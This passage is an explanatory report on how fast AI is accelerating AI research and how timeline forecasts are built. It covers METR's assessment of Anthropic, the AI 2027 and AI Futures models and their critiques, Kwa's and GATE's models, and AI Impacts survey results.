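The scores might also reflect a single jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation, but argues that the internal models METR added rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. So a jump could explain part of the measured change, but probably not all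 of it.

### How much of the change is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for "perhaps" 80 percent of the acceleration. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

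The interviews make a large AI contribution plausible. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and AI had led them to try far more. But another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although some staff saw "signs of life". The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mostly from AI helping people, and the feedback loop still needs them.

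The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted reasoning-focused reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, which could have caused a single speedup like OpenAI's in 2024. nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's faster trend is visible even without the internal models, and that nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not good enough then. The pace of progress at both companies also looks roughly steady after the speedup, which fits a one-time improvement in training. A strong feedback loop should make the pace keep rising. However, a year of noisy scores is too short to distinguish the two explanations, and METR had other evidence that it could not publish.

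The 80 percent figure is hard to check mainly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts, among other things. Anthropic said it was targeting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

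Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and disclosed facts that might reduce that trust. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

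### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

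In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

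METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

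METR's figures support Cotra's reading but don't settle it. Their baseline is Anthropic's average pace over nineteen months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace, which could be higher. If Anthropic's earlier progress really was unusually slow, the difference might be large. However, the policy also counts progress that the company expects, and the estimates have been rising. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, then about 1.7 in the documentation for a later model, and then METR's 1.9.

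The policy also requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubled pace, not the sole cause. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on how the credit is divided. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 when they revised their forecasts.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra also works backwards from METR's estimate to find out how much AI must be helping each researcher. The first assumption is that overall progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms, and that training compute has kept growing at its old pace. Algorithms then have to supply all of the extra progress. If they used to account for half of it, they must now improve 3 times as fast:

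0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If they used to account for two-thirds, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI.

The next assumptions are a Cobb-Douglas model in which researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that experiment compute hasn't grown unusually fast. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply labour by 4 to 9 to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

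Finally, Cotra assumes that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. At the old pace, hiring and growing compute made up for this. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress is perhaps 10, but says it could plausibly be substantially more or less.

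A tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading, coding and everything else in one day. That is a bigger gain than nine extra colleagues per researcher would bring, because people working together get in each other's way. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. If better models raise the uplift further and the process compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

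The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure because each step magnifies it. The table applies the same two formulas to other values in METR's range, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 |
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 3 |
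| 2 times (METR's overall judgement) | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring of 2026 would fit overall progress of only 1.3 to 1.4 times the old pace. Uplift could have grown a lot by October, since code output had been rising quickly and Anthropic's staff had stronger models. METR's figure of 2 could also be too high, and Cotra's second assumption could be wrong if Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments.

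### Did research compute do much of the work?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute probably accounts for much of the company's faster progress. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable. A company that wants the most progress for its money should therefore expand research compute along with labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can run far more experiments without making its final training runs any larger.

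Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI triples the effective labour and the company triples its research compute in response. Progress becomes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If all of METR's 80 percent comes from this combination, AI itself contributes 44 percent of the acceleration, compute 36 percent, and other causes the remaining 20 percent.

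This split assumes that each extra unit of research compute costs Anthropic the same. But a company that moves chips away from customers or training gives up a more valuable use of them each time. If the cost of one more unit rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, the company's best response would be to expand research compute much less, and AI's share of the combined effect would rise from 55 to about 80 percent. Outsiders can't tell where Anthropic falls between these cases without figures for its research compute. METR does not appear to have replied publicly.

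The estimate also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made it useful, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. METR's 80 percent could then be right even if Tadepalli's formula is also right. The formula is more useful for predicting what happens next, because AI labour can grow through better software, while research compute depends on chips and money. Tadepalli also concludes that rules limiting research compute would slow AI more than METR's figure suggests.

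The objection matters even more for Cotra's calculation. If research compute grew in step with labour, algorithmic progress could become 2.5 to 3 times as fast with a labour uplift of only 2.5 to 3, which is close to Kwa's estimate, instead of 6 to 9. Anthropic could then be progressing twice as fast with far less than a tenfold uplift, and its staff's twelvefold figure would be a large exaggeration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is compatible with Tadepalli's account as long as Anthropic can keep adding research compute.

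### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

OpenAI has published more data than Anthropic on how its researchers use AI, but no outside group has estimated in the same way how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

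By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research department ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the human working time. The median researcher used about $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

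These figures measure input. The 3.1 workdays include agents that other agents started, and an agent can spend hours on work that someone then throws away. Like a larger payroll, they are not evidence of a fourfold speedup. OpenAI itself cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace probably won't rise as fast as such figures.

A November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), added more data on results, including experiments, code changes and OpenAI's own version of the capability index. The research intern can do some tasks that take days. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed only 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks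 on the software that runs trained models.

That unevenness limits how much agents can speed up a whole project, because the parts they can't do still take people as long as before. OpenAI says people remain central to its research and still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up a system.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less. Google published success rates on employees' real tasks in the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam used them to estimate Google's real-work horizon at nine minutes. Naam sees the publication as a sign that Google is starting to follow OpenAI's example, and calls Anthropic irresponsible for withholding comparable data while saying it will soon reach its own threshold. The success rates measure how reliable Google's agents are, but not how much they speed up its research. AlphaEvolve's 2025 result, a 1 percent cut in training time, is a more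 direct measure of AI's contribution to Google's models, but it is narrow and old.

### Metrics that would settle more

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how they allocate their compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, which Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor.

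The share of research that AI performs is the most relevant measure for forecasting full automation, but it is hard to define. AI can write nearly all of a company's code while people still make the decisions that determine whether the code is useful. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still lags well behind them in choosing goals. Counting tasks or lines of code would make automation look nearly complete while AI still lagged in choosing goals.

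Compute allocation is easier to measure, and data on it would help resolve the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. If companies reported compute for experiments and final training runs separately, outsiders could see whether research compute grew unusually fast after October 2025. If it did not, Tadepalli's explanation would fail and Cotra's estimate of a very large labour uplift would become more credible.

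## Simulations that turn trends into dates

Every input to an AI forecast is uncertain, from the doubling time of the time horizon to the present uplift. A simulation combines these uncertainties into a single distribution of dates. The forecaster gives each parameter a range of plausible values. The computer picks a value from each range, simulates the coming years and records when each milestone arrives, then repeats the process thousands of times. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone by mid-2027, that date is the 10th percentile. Runs that never reach the milestone are included in the total, which moves the later percentiles to later dates.

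Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation. It shows what a set of assumptions implies when all of them are uncertain at once, but it can't improve the assumptions.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

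The first method extends METR's time-horizon trend, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability in March 2025. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but he set the requirement higher because METR's tasks are easier than real work. His 80 percent confidence range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

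With Lifland's central values, the horizon has to grow 80,000-fold, which takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, the doublings would finish in April 2031. If each took 10 percent less time than the one before, they would finish in April 2028. Lifland gave each of these cases a 45 percent chance and slowing growth the remaining 10 percent. The simulation adds a few months for making the agents cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. It also speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research. Lifland's median date was August 2027.

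Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts when AI reaches the level of the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated how many more months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to reach a superhuman coder. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months to handle month-long tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests and 3 for two smaller gaps. He added 7 months for cost and speed and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which co-authored the forecast, estimated 18 months for working without ready-made tests and 15 for oversights.

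| Median date for a superhuman coder (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | Not estimated |
| RE-Bench method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After adjusting for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes FutureSearch's later date to a different view of what companies would have to do to build such a system.

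### A physicist's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long review of the model's code. One objection is that the faster curve, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10 percent reduction in each successive doubling time also had a large effect on the results, but the original simulation included no range of uncertainty for it.

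titotal also found that the model had acceleration built into every run, including the ones labelled exponential. As AI improved, an equation raised the speed of research towards the level expected from a superhuman coder. When titotal ran the equation backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. In Lifland's version of the RE-Bench method, removing this acceleration moved the median four years later.

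titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit about equally well, so the data could not show which was right. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached only a few months. The forecasters had also fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used their own estimates of the date instead.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He agreed that "exponential" was a misleading label, that a graph they had shared did not represent the model well, and that the RE-Bench step was perhaps unnecessary. But he defended including factors without good data, arguing that leaving them out would also distort the forecast. In response to the nanosecond test, he said that someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also assign a lower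 probability to the accelerating curve. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, with a probability of roughly 25 to 40 percent in his revised models.

Leaving AI's help with research out of a model amounts to assuming that it has no effect, which was already doubtful in 2025. But titotal showed that the 2027 date depended mainly on the forecasters' judgement about how progress would accelerate, and the number of graphs made this easy to miss. Lifland's revision that spring moved his medians 15 to 18 months later, mostly because it better accounted for ideas becoming harder to find.

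### Three stages in one loop

The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast in December 2025 and covers the whole path from present coding agents to superintelligence. It repeats the same calculation at each time step:

- Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, along an S-curve.
- AI and human coders together supply coding labour, with diminishing returns. Ten times as many coders working in parallel count for about as much as coders working three times as fast.
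- Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
- The number of experiments, multiplied by research taste, gives research effort. That effort raises software efficiency, and with it effective compute, for the next step, by less and less as ideas get harder to find.

The first stage lasts until the Automated Coder arrives. The December version uses the time horizon only to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder must reach and how quickly successive doublings of the horizon get easier. The S-curve for coding tasks levels off at 105 percent because a ceiling of exactly 100 percent would always leave some tasks for people to do.

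In the second stage, the company has so much coding labour that adding more helps less and less, because experiments also need compute. Progress towards a Superhuman AI Researcher then depends mostly on research taste. The model assumes that a top researcher gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one. It uses the speed at which AI has crossed the human range on other tasks to estimate how fast AI will cross this one.

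The third stage begins once AI does all of the research. Better research taste makes research more productive, which produces AI with still better taste. This loop accelerates without more compute only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median values, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling of AI's speedup takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of his runs, though, each doubling takes less time than the last. Because compute keeps growing, most of the other runs still reach superintelligence, but more slowly.

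This last stage has the least evidence behind it. On the model's scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher, about the level of superintelligence, would get about 45 times as much from each experiment, before the model's cap on taste applies. Nobody has observed a researcher anywhere near that level, so no data can show whether the scale still works there. The AI Futures Project considers the model the best available for this phase, but Kokotajlo trusts it less here than for the arrival of the Automated Coder.

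### Why the dates moved back, then forward

With Lifland's median values, the time horizon method from *AI 2027* put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming an accelerating trend. The new model put it in December 2031.

| Change in the December 2025 model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
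| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year later |

The largest change was to the built-in acceleration that titotal had criticized. Part of that change corrected a programming error. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this error shifted their median by about nine months.

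Only about seven months of the five-year delay came from 80 percent horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from improvements to the forecasting model. The new date therefore did not mean that AI had slowed down, and agentic coding improved faster than the forecasters expected over the following months.

That progress moved the dates earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at his new rate. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early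 2032 to mid-2030.

The forecasts were still very sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. In December, Kokotajlo had calculated that a constant doubling time would push his Automated Coder forecast back five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that varying the parameter that controls the curve's acceleration over a wider range can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

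### Horizon, revenue and uplift

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder, then extends the trend to that revenue. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers, and nobody knows what revenue corresponds to full automation of coding.

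The team's favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method follows the gain above 1:

uplift(t) − 1 = (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

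| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | February 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The last row uses the lower of the two results from METR's second trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The requirement of 32 comes from the full model's median case. Kokotajlo chose 20 because the model does not account for a company's option to let AI do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

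The choice of threshold matters much less here than it does for the time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by four months, whereas forecasters disagree about the required time horizon by factors of hundreds. The data are the weak point. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The raw answers imply a doubling time of about two months, but Lifland and colleagues lengthened it because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend.

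If staff always overstate their gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. But they may have overstated it more as the models improved. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gain in value rose from 1.3 to 2 times in the year to March 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. The same workers expected only 2.5 times by March 2027. At that pace, the gain would double every 20 months and the Automated Coder would not arrive until late 2033.

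In the full model, the gain grows faster than this as AI takes over the last coding tasks, and it also depends on growth in compute and staff. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since he chose the inputs before calculating the results. However, he chose them all with a general view of AI progress in mind, and the methods share the model's assumptions about compute and research. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple version before he chose his uplift values.

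### Three forecasters, one model

The three forecasters published these dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026, on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

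(Lifland and colleagues replaced these forecasts with earlier ones in November.)

All three saw at least a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. Their medians differ by just over two years at most, but their 90th percentiles differ by up to 40 years. They disagree much less about whether coding could soon be automated than about how long it might take if current trends fail.

Part of the difference comes from the parameters. Lifland expects uplift to grow more slowly than Kokotajlo does, and Kokotajlo's five months was a compromise, made partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. For the milestones after the Automated Coder, how quickly AI gains research taste matters most. Kokotajlo set this speed at 3 on the model's scale, Halstead at about 2.7 and Lifland at 2.3.

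The rest comes from adjustments the forecasters made after seeing the model's output. Halstead's simulation gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent, which moved the 90th percentile from about 2035 to 2050. Lifland moved his dates later than the model's, as he had in December.

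Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output and moved his median one month earlier because of a comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated real progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at 75 percent, which would put the Automated Coder's arrival in mid-2027.

Halstead also adjusted how long the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI can take. Because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, Halstead capped the step at two, five or ten years in some runs and set no cap in others. In a quarter of the runs, Halstead also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the equations miss. These corrections are reasonable, but they mean the speed of the fastest and slowest runs partly reflects limits Halstead set by hand.

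New evidence has moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians by similar amounts. The gap between their medians was a little over two years at the start of 2026, two years in April and just over two years in August. The evidence from those months evidently had little bearing on what they disagree about, such as how far to trust a model that has never predicted anything like this.

### The same question with eight parameters

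The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a model with eight in about 15 hours, to see how much of the forecast survives without the details. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises. σ is the same S-curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The term L / (1 − f) assumes that AI does its share of tasks instantly while people concentrate on the rest.

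A rough calculation by hand shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoints of his ranges, going from 37.5 to 99 percent requires about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would reach 99 percent in 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. In the simulation, automation speeds up progress, but progress also slows as new ideas get harder to find and as staff and compute grow more slowly from 2029. The median run reaches 99 percent in 2032.

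Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In it, AI never does all of the research, research taste isn't a separate skill, and the time horizon plays no part. The exponent for labour is also small, so with the middle values, multiplying effective labour by 100 makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. Most runs still increase research output 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, mainly because compute keeps growing. This is good evidence that very rapid progress in the 2030s doesn't depend on the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model.

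Kwa's model is weaker evidence for the date. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His own model gives a later date only if automation is slow and ideas quickly become harder to find. But the ranges for those two parameters are educated guesses, and the model assumes that automating the last tasks will take no larger an increase in capability than automating earlier ones. Kwa couldn't test the model on the past because AI did so little AI research before 2025. He describes his views as less certain than the model's output.

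### Adding the economy

Both models take the growth of compute and staff as given. In Kwa's model, compute growth slows after 2029 even in runs where AI already does most of the research, although AI that capable would probably attract enormous investment. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead calculates investment within the model.

In each period, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, chips and data centres, AI research and other capital. Spending on AI produces effective compute. Larger training runs increase the number of tasks AI can do, and more compute for running the models increases the number of digital workers for each task. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. Rapid expansion costs extra, since factories and data centres take time to build. Users can choose whether workers who lose their jobs to AI move to other tasks or leave the labour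 force.

With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. This is probably too early, because the model's planner has perfect foresight and can invest in AI before there is any sign of a return. Real investors don't know whether ten times as much compute will automate many more jobs. An optional part of GATE makes its simulated investors learn this as they go, which should slow investment. GATE also ignores shortages of training data. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* adds that the model has more than forty parameters and that its optional parts can make the simulation unstable.

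| Model | What determines the milestone | Growth of compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* time horizon method (April 2025) | Time horizon | Set by the forecaster | Superhuman coder in August 2027 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Time horizon | Set by the forecaster | Automated Coder in late 2030 (Lifland, before adjustments) |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Horizon, uplift and revenue | Set by the forecaster | Automated Coder between November 2027 and January 2030 (three medians, after adjustments) |
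| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | Share of research tasks AI can do | Set by the forecaster | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
| *GATE* (March 2025) | Compute requirement based on the human brain | Follows from investment | AGI in 2034 |

GATE's date depends heavily on its compute requirement, which has the same weakness as the estimates in Cotra's 2020 report. Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model, which uses a similar requirement, shows how much such inputs matter. With Davidson's original settings, it gave a date of 2040 for AGI. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same equations give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

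## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

The dates from a simulation depend on parameters that a few people choose. Surveys, panels and markets collect judgements from hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom never build a model. In these forecasts, the date by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving ranges from about 2030 to 2116.

### Four waves of the AI Impacts survey

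AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions each time. It invites everyone it can reach who recently published at leading venues (two conferences at first, six venues since 2023). AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the project invited about 20,000 people in 2023 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would not be especially likely to accept. Respondents could earn around $50 for taking part, regardless of how accurate their forecasts proved.

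| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labour covers every occupation. The 2024 wave had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

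The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Some change makes sense, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. If researchers had learned that HLMI was 13 years closer, their dates for the steps toward it should have moved more. The date for full automation was even less stable, moving 26 years later and then 48 years earlier.

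Only 15 percent of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, which would be a serious problem if the rest held different views. AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many who didn't respond and found that they differed fairly little from those who did. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the survey's date slightly earlier. Safety researchers probably responded more often than others, but only about a tenth of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.

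### A year or a probability

The gap between the survey's two question formats is already visible in the median answers before any curve fitting, which Adamczewski published. (The longest period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for full automation.)

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
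| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 or 50 years | 50% | 10% |

Researchers who named the year when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance chose one 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50 percent only at 40 years. The gap also appears for milestones that are easy to picture, such as AI doing a retail salesperson's job. When researchers gave probabilities for that milestone, the median was 50 percent by 2043, but when they named the year with a 50 percent chance, about 85 percent chose one before 2043. This may be because cautious people give a low probability for a fixed year but, when asked for a year, still tend to pick one within a working lifetime.

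Answer formats can distort small probabilities by far more than the doubling of the HLMI date. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) calculates the ratio between the two medians as 750,000.

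### Turning thousands of answers into one curve

Grace and colleagues average the probabilities for each calendar year rather than the years people gave. A few people typed enormous numbers, which pushed the mean answer for when full automation becomes 90 percent likely to about a million years.

Averaging the forecasts gives bold minorities a lot of influence. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90, 5 and 5 percent. The mean is 33 percent and the median is 5. In the survey data, a curve based on medians starts lower than the mean, because most respondents think early arrival is very unlikely, and later overtakes it. Adamczewski used medians and also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, which gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very little confidence that medians are the better choice, so 2073 is best read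 as a sign of how much the method affects the result.

A single date also hides how much the researchers disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, many answers cluster near zero and many others near 100 percent, so an average near 50 percent reflects two confident groups rather than shared uncertainty.

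### The LEAP panel

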